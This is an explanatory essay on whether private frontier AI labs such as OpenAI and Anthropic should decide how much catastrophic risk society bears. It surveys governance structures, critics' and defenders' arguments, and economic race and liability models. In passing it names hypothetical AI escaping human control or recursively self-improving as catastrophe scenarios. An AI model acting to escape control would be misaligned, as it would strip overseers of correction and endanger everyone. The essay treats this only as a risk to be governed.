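# The Case That Private Frontier AI Labs Are Unfit to Hold Catastrophic Risk

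## What the charge of unfitness says

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The leaders of several say that such systems could one day kill a great many people or escape human control, and they keep building them. Critics from different political traditions have concluded that these companies should not decide how much of that danger everyone else lives with. Defenders reply that the companies know the technology best and that the likely replacements could be worse.

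A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. "Private" in this debate means non-governmental, since the public can buy shares in several of these labs or their parent companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and reorganized in 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit technically still controls it, as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation without a parent company. Anthropic (2026) reported that its shares started trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, a listed company. Elon Musk's AI lab is part of SpaceX,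 which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). China's leading labs include DeepSeek, an offshoot of a hedge fund, and Alibaba, a listed internet group.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or extinction. OpenAI once drew up a scale of AI dangers. William Saunders, who worked for three years on the company's teams for controlling advanced AI, quoted it in his 2024 essay *Principles for the AGI Race*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do roughly what most humans can.) The top level, "Critical", included a model that could help someone create a new pathogen and cause millions of deaths, and one that could do AI research entirely on its own and so start a runaway cycle of self-improvement.

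A custodian is whoever has the effective power to decide how much catastrophic risk to take and when to stop. The definition specifies effective power because a board can have a formal veto that nobody expects it to use.

### The five premises

Pieced together from its various advocates, the argument runs like this:

1. Frontier AI puts whole populations at risk of catastrophe, not just the labs' customers and shareholders.
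2. The labs now decide how much of that risk everyone takes.
3. The labs' incentives, their ownership and the weakness of outside accountability distort those decisions.
4. The labs' internal safeguards, such as mission-minded boards and published safety policies, do not repair the distortion.
5. Some other custodian, available in practice, would do better.

Lab leaders mostly grant the first premise, and the second describes the United States fairly accurately. Saunders recalls that while OpenAI was drafting its scale of dangers, he noticed that the draft left open whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the Critical level. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether one couldn't imagine wanting to. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI then committed not to release models at the top two levels unless it could first reduce the risk. But the chief executive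 remained the main judge of whether it had done so, and he could overrule the group that advised him. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can now also halt a release, but it is still part of OpenAI.

OpenAI no longer defends this arrangement in principle. It wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and proposed that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate the most capable models before release. But the center could only recommend precautions, not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead without penalty. Government would set the rules on testing and disclosure, while the lab would still decide whether to release each model. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more cautious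 promise that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). That promise also leaves the company to judge what safety requires.

The third premise rests on the worry that a lab keeps much of the gain from moving fast, while strangers bear most of the possible harm. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, support this worry with history. In their account, people who feared corporate AI founded first OpenAI and then Anthropic, each time claiming that their lab could be trusted where others could not, and each time market incentives turned the lab into the sort of corporation its founders had feared. This argument about motive gives a reason to expect bad decisions but doesn't identify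 any, so a defender can fairly ask for examples.

Disputes about the fourth premise concern what the fine print allows a trustee or a committee to stop, and whether either has ever stopped anything. Evidence about the labs alone cannot establish the fifth premise, which also requires looking at the other candidates. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has mused that it might be better if building AGI were a government project. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the labs' opponents are not the only people who entertain the idea.

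### Three meanings of "unfit"

The charge of unfitness can take three forms, and much of the dispute consists of people answering one that the other side did not make. The absolute charge is that a lab falls below a standard of care that anyone taking such risks should meet. It does not need the fifth premise. The comparative charge is that an available alternative would handle the risks better, and it depends on the fifth premise. The charge about rights is that a lab has no right to make decisions about such risks, however well it would make them. It needs only the first two premises and a moral principle about who may endanger whom.

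Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI-safety researchers who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, judge the labs by an absolute standard. In an online supplement to the book, *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they argue that even the cautious labs are reckless and that observers are "grading on a curve". Their main example is Anthropic. They write that in a normal industry, nobody would praise the restraint of a company whose own chief executive admits that it endangers billions of people. By their account, that chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a civilization-level catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. They also think that no team using anything like present methods could build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, without disaster.

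Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that competition will put careless companies out of business. They point to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Both are still very large companies. But government regulators oversaw both of them throughout, so the examples weaken the case for relying on competition and do little to support relying on oversight instead.

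Calling the labs unfit in absolute terms requires a standard, and Saunders offers the more developed one. He argues that nobody should impose a serious risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. The best evidence would be a mathematical proof that the harm cannot happen, though he considers this out of reach for AI. Next is a safety case (a structured argument that dangerous behavior cannot occur) that the scientific community broadly accepts, followed by extensive testing that tries and fails to bring out dangerous abilities. Patching a specific dangerous behavior without understanding its cause ranks lower, and he already considers that unacceptable. "Vibes" rank last. Benefits that exceed the harms by a tenth would not justify a gamble, but benefits ten times as large might, after independent review. Some physicists had feared that the first atomic bomb test, in 1945,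 might ignite the atmosphere, and Saunders suggests that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too much.

Amodei's figure is at least a hundred times higher than that. The comparison is loose, since Amodei was estimating where the whole technology might lead and Saunders was thinking of a single decision, but the gap is wide enough to show why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. The absolute charge has to be judged on evidence about a lab's own conduct, such as its testing, its accidents, and the promises it kept or dropped, regardless of whether the lab is better than its rivals or a government.

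The labs' defenders mostly contest the comparative charge. Dean Ball is the most useful of them to read because he concedes so much. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that researchers do not fully understand AI systems or how to control them, and supports the view that frontier labs' practices pose unique risks to society. But Ball doubts that a central regulator would adapt quickly enough, so he proposes that government license several private bodies to certify labs. Labs that opted in would accept a heightened standard of care, and in return the law would shield them from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Oversight would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because rules tied to a particular model go out of date as models change almost weekly.

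This is a serious design with two weaknesses. A lab that dislikes the standard can decline to join, and a lab that joins gets relief from one of the few outside pressures that labs now face. Ball's employment is also relevant. He wrote the proposal as a think-tank scholar and later advised the White House on AI. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he announced that he would join OpenAI on July 6, 2026 to lead a team on frontier policy, while keeping editorial control of his newsletter. One reason he gave was his belief that labs will shape, if not fully make, some of the most important decisions about governing AI.

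Ball has since explained his distrust of central control in more detail. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) describes a state that could automate its soldiers and police and draw its revenue from data centers, and so would no longer need its people's cooperation. Ball wants no single actor, company or government, to dominate. If his fear is sound, a government takeover of the labs could cause its own catastrophe, which would weaken the fifth premise. Amodei similarly named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, in the January essay excerpted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026).

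Adam Thierer defends private development on more familiar free-market grounds. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every major technology attracts calls for state control. He rejects both outright government ownership and the "soft" kind, in which the state takes shares or a cut of profits. He thinks markets discover which ideas work, and that officials would stifle this discovery by choosing among firms and technical designs. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable rules. His argument has force on innovation and competition, but little against someone who thinks the labs are taking an intolerable gamble, because faster discovery is part of what that person fears.

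The charge about rights is an old one in political thought and is hard to settle with data. Saunders holds that whoever takes a high-risk decision should seek the broadest legitimate authority available, involve people with no money or power at stake, and not hand power to anyone who can't be held to account. He thinks company executives instead see such decisions as theirs by right. Noah Smith, an economics writer, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of the state. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, written after the US Department of War had tried to coerce Anthropic over military use of its models, he argues that the nation-state must keep a monopoly on the use of force. Fortune (2026) reported that even Amodei has told an interviewer he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power has gathered in a few companies, "almost by accident".

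The charge of unfitness concerns who can overrule a lab, what it must disclose and to whom, and whether the people at risk had any say, so a spotless safety record would not answer it. A defender's best reply is that societies routinely let companies do dangerous things within legal limits. The question then is whether such limits exist for AI. The principle also applies more widely than some critics of the labs would like. Saunders extends it to governments, noting that the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was kept secret from most of Congress.

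### Ackerman's case for nationalization

The journalist Spencer Ackerman writes from the anti-corporate left and has covered national security for years. He takes his main premise from the AI labs and their investors, who say that AI is vital to US security. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, Ackerman's late 2025 essay in Forever Wars, argues that if the technology matters that much, it is too important to leave with a few billionaires, and that only the state has the power to take it from them.

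Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president wide powers over civilian goods and services that national security requires. He concedes that current law may not allow outright nationalization. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry, and a year later Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman proposes waiting for the AI investment bubble to burst. When the companies ask to be rescued, the government could put them into receivership or impose contract terms just short of confiscation.

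By the fall of 2026, Ackerman had become blunter. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He attacked a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this as permission for anything smaller, which is a stretch, since a threshold for blocking a release need not excuse the harm below it. His stronger complaint is that a company subject to the threshold was helping to write it. Three days later, after many readers had taken the column for a bailout proposal, Ackerman (2026) clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he wanted the owners to get nothing. A reader had told him that France paid handsomely for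 the industries it nationalized in the 1980s, and he rejected that model. He called the matter "a sovereignty question".

Ackerman is not sure that the labs are building anything capable of mass killing, and he allows that the talk of extinction may be true, or may be hype or fraud. His argument holds either way, because it is about who should have power over something its owners call strategic. For the same reason, it does little to support the fifth premise. He imagines the military in operational control of the data centers but offers no evidence that it would take less risk with the systems they run.

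### The alternative custodians

There are four broad alternatives. Under binding regulation, the labs stay private, but a public body can set conditions and, in the stronger versions, block a release. Public-private partnership ranges from Ball's licensed certifiers to government shareholdings. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for the public to own half of the large AI companies, and President Trump has hinted that he likes the idea of public stakes, though his former AI adviser David Sacks objects, as Ma reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (2026). Under nationalization, the state takes ownership of a company or its key assets. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies; a government can gain a great deal of control over a lab without owning it. Prohibition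 would stop everyone, including states, from building systems beyond some level of capability.

Showing that the labs are unfit doesn't establish which of these remedies is right. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no team can do this safely, a nationalized lab would fail too, and they want world leaders to end the race altogether. Someone who objects mainly to the profit motive should be wary of public shareholdings, which would give the government its own financial interest in speed. Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI because he had lost trust in its leadership, supported a fairly mild measure, SB 1047. This California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required labs to report on their risk assessments and protected employees who raised alarms. Saunders noted that it would still have let private companies make decisions about risks to society.

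## What economic and moral theory predicts

If a lab keeps much of the gain from moving fast while strangers bear most of the possible harm, economists call that harm an externality because it falls on people who didn't make the decision. A factory that pollutes a river is the textbook case. The problem is worse with frontier AI because the possible harm is so large that no company could pay for it.

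In a simple example with invented figures, a firm can launch an AI system that will either succeed or cause a catastrophe. Success earns the firm $1 trillion. A catastrophe costs it everything it owns, also $1 trillion, and nobody can take more from it than that. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the firm expects to come out ahead when (1 − p) × 1 is greater than p × 1, so it accepts any risk below 50 percent. Society gains $10 trillion from success, including the firm's profit, cheaper goods and new medicines, and loses $100 trillion in a catastrophe. It expects to come out ahead only when (1 − p) × 10 is greater than p × 100, so its limit is 10/110, or about 9 percent. At a risk of 30 percent, the firm expects to make $0.4 trillion and society expects to lose $23 trillion.

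If a court could somehow make the firm pay the full $100 trillion, the firm's limit would drop to 1/101, or about 1 percent. The firm would bear the entire loss but still collect only a tenth of the gain, so it would turn down risks between 1 and 9 percent that society would want it to take. Defenders of private development can fairly argue that a policy that only makes companies pay for the harm they do can make them too cautious, because they are also underpaid for the good they do.

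### When nobody can pay the damages

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it could cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most anyone can collect. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

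In Shavell's model, more care costs more but makes an accident less likely. The efficient level of care minimizes the cost of care plus the expected loss, which means adding precautions until the last dollar spent prevents just one dollar of expected harm. A judgment-proof firm can't pay the full loss, so it does roughly the same calculation with its own assets in place of that loss. If its assets are small enough, it takes no care at all. It also has little reason to buy insurance, since most of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay.

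The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. A firm may therefore find proper care worthwhile even when its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause. But a court has to know what proper care is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and that many safety practices are still at an early stage, which leaves a court with little to measure a lab against.

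Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls extinction an extreme judgment-proof problem, since nobody would be left to hold to account. Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. He would have courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that labs pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe. He concedes in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, that this fails for dangers that give no warning. Trout would instead make developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that future generations have no remedy, because they can't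 penalize a company that exists today.

Economic theory predicts that private labs will underspend on safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models companies that deploy AI agents and choose how much to spend on verifying the agents' work. In the model, as the liability a company actually faces approaches zero, its verification budget falls toward the lowest feasible level. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about labs' decisions to scale up and release models, where the cost of a possible catastrophe is missing from the accounts.

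Trout now gives less weight to his own argument that labs are judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), he asked whether labs could pay a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on their mid-2025 finances, he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, many startups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might manage by raising more money. The leading labs have grown richer since, so the argument now applies mainly to harms far above $20 billion. It applies fully to those, but Trout came to think that other distortions matter at least as much. His intuition is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. He thinks they are driven by a race for market share that they believe will also decide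 who controls the most important technology in history. Competition pushes labs to fix faults that customers notice, such as made-up answers, but gives them much less reason to work on preventing rare disasters.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the remedy he favors, compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes. But his finding about judgment-proofness goes against his own earlier work, which makes it more credible.

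### The race to the precipice

Racing means spending less time or care on safety because a rival might otherwise get ahead. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the simple model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60 percent chance of disaster.

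The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. Each team values building a safe AI itself at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 minus a number called enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but more caution lowers its score and tempts the follower to overtake it by being more reckless. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win with anything just under 0.3, which is worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the follower will cut its precautions and overtake. If the leader drops to 0.4, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to win. Letting the leader win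 is now worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the follower no longer gains by overtaking. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The leader would choose complete safety if its lead were 0.5 or more, and no precautions if the teams were tied.

The average danger across all the leads that chance might produce depends on the number of teams and what they know. This table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity set to 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

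| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team then can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win it the race. Teams that can see the race is close have a strong incentive to cut corners.

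Later models complicate this finding about information. Armstrong and colleagues had each team choose once, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms speed up or slow down at any moment in response to each other. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Secrecy therefore looks dangerous in a long contest, even though it looks protective in a single round. The long contest is closer to reality, since labs release models every few months.

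In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to separate the effect of racing for a prize from the effect of labs ignoring the hazard they impose on others. In the model, three labs each decide how much computing power to put into making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research time to catch up but delays the payoff. If the three labs acted as one, they would accept another month of delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for the later payoff. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, so its threshold is 0.75 points. When speed also improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, the threshold rises to 8.3 points.

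In this scenario the racing labs face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk falls to 12 percent without the prize for speed, and to 6 percent if the labs coordinate. With two racing labs it is 53 percent, and with four it is 81 percent. How much of the risk seems to come from competition depends on which factor is removed first. Removing the prize first makes competition seem responsible for nearly all of it, but if each lab counted the full hazard from its own work and still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33 percent. The order matters because the two factors multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight to every reason for hurrying.

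In Gan's model, labs that coordinate still ignore losses to anyone but themselves, so a merger of all the labs would end the race but leave the gap in the toy example unchanged. Requiring a minimum level of safety spending also helps only partly, because the labs use some of the extra safety to go faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent.

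There is a little evidence, from an experiment in which no one's life was at risk, that people behave as the race models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had players choose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponents' earlier actions, and appetite for risk alone did not explain their choices.

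### Developers would die too

If an AI escaped human control and caused human extinction, the people who run the labs would die along with their families and everyone else. They couldn't avoid the harm the way a factory owner can by living upstream of the factory's pollution. This suggests that the externality argument fails where the stakes are highest, because a chief executive who expects to die in the accident doesn't need the threat of a lawsuit to be careful.

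This objection defeats the simplest version of the toy example, in which the decision-maker can lose only money. The usual reply is that a developer's own life is a tiny part of the total loss, while the developer keeps much of the gain. The size of the loss alone does not set the developer apart, because everyone else's life is also one in eight billion. If the gains were spread as evenly as the deaths, a completely selfish developer would accept the same odds as the average person.

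The problem is that a founder gains more from success than an ordinary person does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ordinary person values what AI might bring at a hundredth of the value of staying alive. That person would accept a risk of death of up to about 1 percent. A founder who would also get a fortune, enormous influence and a place in history might value success at a tenth of the value of staying alive, and would accept up to about 9 percent. The founder would accept about nine times the risk, even though both would die in the same catastrophe. Money alone may not create so large a difference, since another billion dollars does little for someone who already has several, but power and glory might.

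The race models already account for this objection, since a disaster in them ruins every team. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) explains why this may not slow anyone down. As an illustration, suppose a finished system is worth V to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other player. Deployment costs 1 and is safe with probability 80 percent, and a catastrophe causes each player a loss of 100. A player who deploys expects 0.8V − 20 − 1, while a player who waits as the rival deploys expects −20. The expected catastrophe loss of 20 is the same in both cases, so each player prefers to go first whenever V exceeds 1.25. Yet deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 26.25. Between these two values, which Tan calls the suicide region, a rational player deploys despite expecting a net loss. Raising the loss from catastrophe from 100 to 1,000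 widens the region but leaves its lower bound at 1.25.

The argument depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will go ahead and be just as dangerous. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back preserves the peace, so fear of ruin restrains it. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar restraint among AI firms that care only about profit. In their model, two firms face no risk until the more advanced one outpaces safety research. The further ahead of that research it gets, the more likely a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing can no longer be a stable outcome of the kind they study, and the firms slow down out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of hazard, either outcome can be stable, so identical firms facing identical risks might race or hold back depending on what each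 expects the other to do.

So shared fate can restrain labs only if they believe that the danger is high and that their own restraint would reduce it. The objection weakens the commercial version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues. An enmity of 0.5 means that a rival's safe success is half as bad as a disaster, which is a strange view to hold over market share if the disaster would kill you. With enmity at 0.1, any lead above 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. High enmity makes more sense for someone who thinks the wrong winner would enslave the world or destroy it by accident.

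### When beliefs do the work

A lab leader can make a dangerous decision without any bad incentive. In the toy example, society's limit is a 9 percent chance of catastrophe, so a leader who sincerely estimates 2 percent should go ahead by that standard, even with no shares, salary or rivals. Someone who estimates 20 percent will think the decision monstrous. They disagree about a fact, and an independent assessment of the danger might settle that disagreement, but making the leader liable for damages will not.

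Tan also considers the case where a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If the rival's system in the example above has a 70 percent chance of being safe instead of 80, going first has an extra benefit of 100 × 0.1 = 10, because it replaces a more dangerous launch with a less dangerous one. This "saviour premium" is bigger than the cost of deployment, so the player would launch even a system with no commercial value. The premium grows with the size of the feared catastrophe, so the people most frightened of AI can have the strongest reason to build it first.

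That calculation doesn't involve greed, but it is a justification only if the belief is true. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on AI risk, doubts that it is. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he sees in the founding of xAI the same distrust of earlier labs that produced OpenAI and Anthropic. The founders of these labs can't all be right that their own lab is the safest. There is also a selection effect, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When several groups could each go ahead alone, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to move first, even if the average estimate is accurate and everyone means well.

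Häggström dismisses the idea that lab leaders don't know about the risk, since they have discussed it in public for years. He suspects their motives are a mixture of commercial pressure, the belief that their own lab must win, a macho confidence that "we can handle it", and the thought that someone else will build the technology anyway. The toy example covers only the commercial pressure. If the other motives matter as much, a lab with no shareholders could still be a bad custodian.

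### Consent and tolerable risk

Even with perfect incentives and accurate beliefs, a company might not have the right to take the risk. Häggström illustrates this with a taxi ride. You and two family members are in the back seat when a bridge ahead starts to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, but the driver at least asked. Häggström observes that the AI companies have asked few if any of the eight billion people whose lives are at stake.

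No risk can be zero, so some level must be tolerable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which seems a lot for one product. Häggström hesitates to rest his case on this figure, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses leads to notorious puzzles in decision theory. He borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström declines to name a number, but says his is far below the present danger, which he judges to be in double digits, and that developers should have to show before release that the risk is small.

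He also warns that Aaronson's 2 percent limit covers AI development as a whole. If each new model were allowed its own 2 percent risk, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would pass one-half by the 35th release. A lab that judges each of its products separately, and ignores its rivals' products, can stay within its limit every time and still contribute to a total risk that nobody would have accepted.

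In medicine, a patient must give informed consent and may refuse. Häggström concedes that this doesn't carry over to technology that affects everyone. If every person had a veto, nobody could build anything large, but without a veto it isn't really informed consent. So he asks for democratic consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know something about it. When he wrote, in August 2025, he saw neither condition met. On his view, nobody may impose a risk of extinction on others without their authority, though they can give it collectively. Defenders reply that societies routinely allow dangerous industries within legal limits, but that practice relies on correcting the limits after accidents. Nobody could correct them after extinction, which is a reason to insist on consent beforehand.

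Aaronson's case for accepting 2 percent is that inaction has costs too. Other things threaten humanity, and advanced AI might save us from them. Nearer to hand, people will die of diseases that an earlier AI might have cured. These costs belong in the calculation, and they are why society's limit in the toy example is 9 percent and not zero. But they bear on how much risk is worth taking, and a company doesn't gain the authority to take it by being right about the benefits. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still has to ask. The cost of delay is also smaller than the cost of never building the technology. Tan notes that gains lost to delay are finite and mostly recoverable, while the worst result of going too early is neither. (For people who die waiting, of course, the loss is permanent.)

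Lab leaders often say that rivals will proceed whatever their own lab does. This is partly right about their incentives, since Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. But in his scenario each additional racer also adds danger, so joining the race isn't harmless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and argues that racing isn't in a racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. Häggström compares the lab leaders' excuse to always betraying one's partner in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He thinks this explains the behavior but doesn't excuse it. At most, the argument that rivals will proceed anyway supports a lab that stays in the race while pressing for a common rule to end it, not a lab that resists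 such a rule.

States may also lack the authority to take this risk, which is a problem for critics who want them to take over from the labs. Americans are about 4 percent of humanity. An elected government in Washington could claim consent from them, or from a majority of them, but not from the other 96 percent, and the government in Beijing would have a weaker claim even at home. Häggström's precedent for a gamble with the whole world is the atomic bomb test of 1945, a government project. The physicists assigned to check the danger to the atmosphere thought it very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", and the government went ahead. Voters can at least remove a government, so it has a better claim than a company does. But the argument from consent ultimately leads either to an international agreement, which Häggström wants after strict regulation in the United States, or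 to nobody building the technology at all.

### States in the same race

The race model doesn't require the teams to be companies. Tan's two players are sovereign states, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Trout notes that governments can't pay for an extinction either.

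The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues show that moving AI development from private labs to governments might not reduce the risk of disaster. Five labs with enmity at 0.5 and full knowledge of one another face a 67 percent chance of disaster. If governments merge these labs into two national projects and enmity stays the same, the risk drops to 42 percent. But if enmity doubles to 1, because each government regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster, the risk returns to 67 percent.

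Governments might also do better than this, because they can sign treaties and are responsible for more of the people at risk than a company's shareholders are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium on superintelligence, and argues that self-interest alone could lead them to the moratorium. Other remedies would leave the labs in private hands. In Tan's model, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets a large enough share of the prize, but the sharing would have to be drastic. With the numbers used above, the loser would need about 49 percent. Schuett and colleagues assume both that labs' incentives diverge from the public interest and that labs are best placed to improve safety practices, so they recommend that regulators supervise the labs closely.

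None of the percentages was measured, and nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic or between Washington and Beijing. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose how strongly the market rewards speed so that the labs in his model would race as fast as he had assumed. No value for that reward reproduces the assumed pace if the risk at full speed is under about 12 percent, or if the most dangerous period of development lasts less than about 13 months.

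## Legal structures meant to put mission above profit

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected commercial pressure to distort their decisions, and both companies have legal documents meant to guard against it. Charters, stock-market filings and settlements are good evidence of who has the authority to stop a lab, but weaker evidence of whether anyone would use that authority.

### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

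OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). Directors of an ordinary Delaware company run it for the shareholders' benefit, so they generally have to defend safety spending as good for the business in the long run. PBC directors also have to weigh the public purpose in the company's charter and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

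Delaware's statute sets no weights for this balancing. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no personal conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. If a lab's tests left real doubt about whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, a board that read the results would probably meet this standard whether it released the model or held it back. PBC status legally protects directors who put safety first but rarely forces them to do so, which is the main reason critics call it weak.

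The intended beneficiaries of the public purpose have no right to sue. Only shareholders can challenge the balance that directors strike, and together they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so 2 percent would have been $30 billion of stock. Because the company is now listed, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price. A group of worried citizens could buy enough stock to sue, but it would still have to win under a test that favors the directors.

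A PBC can also give up its status. The board must propose a charter amendment, and a majority of the voting shares must ordinarily approve it.

### OpenAI's move from charity to company

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders. The state's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

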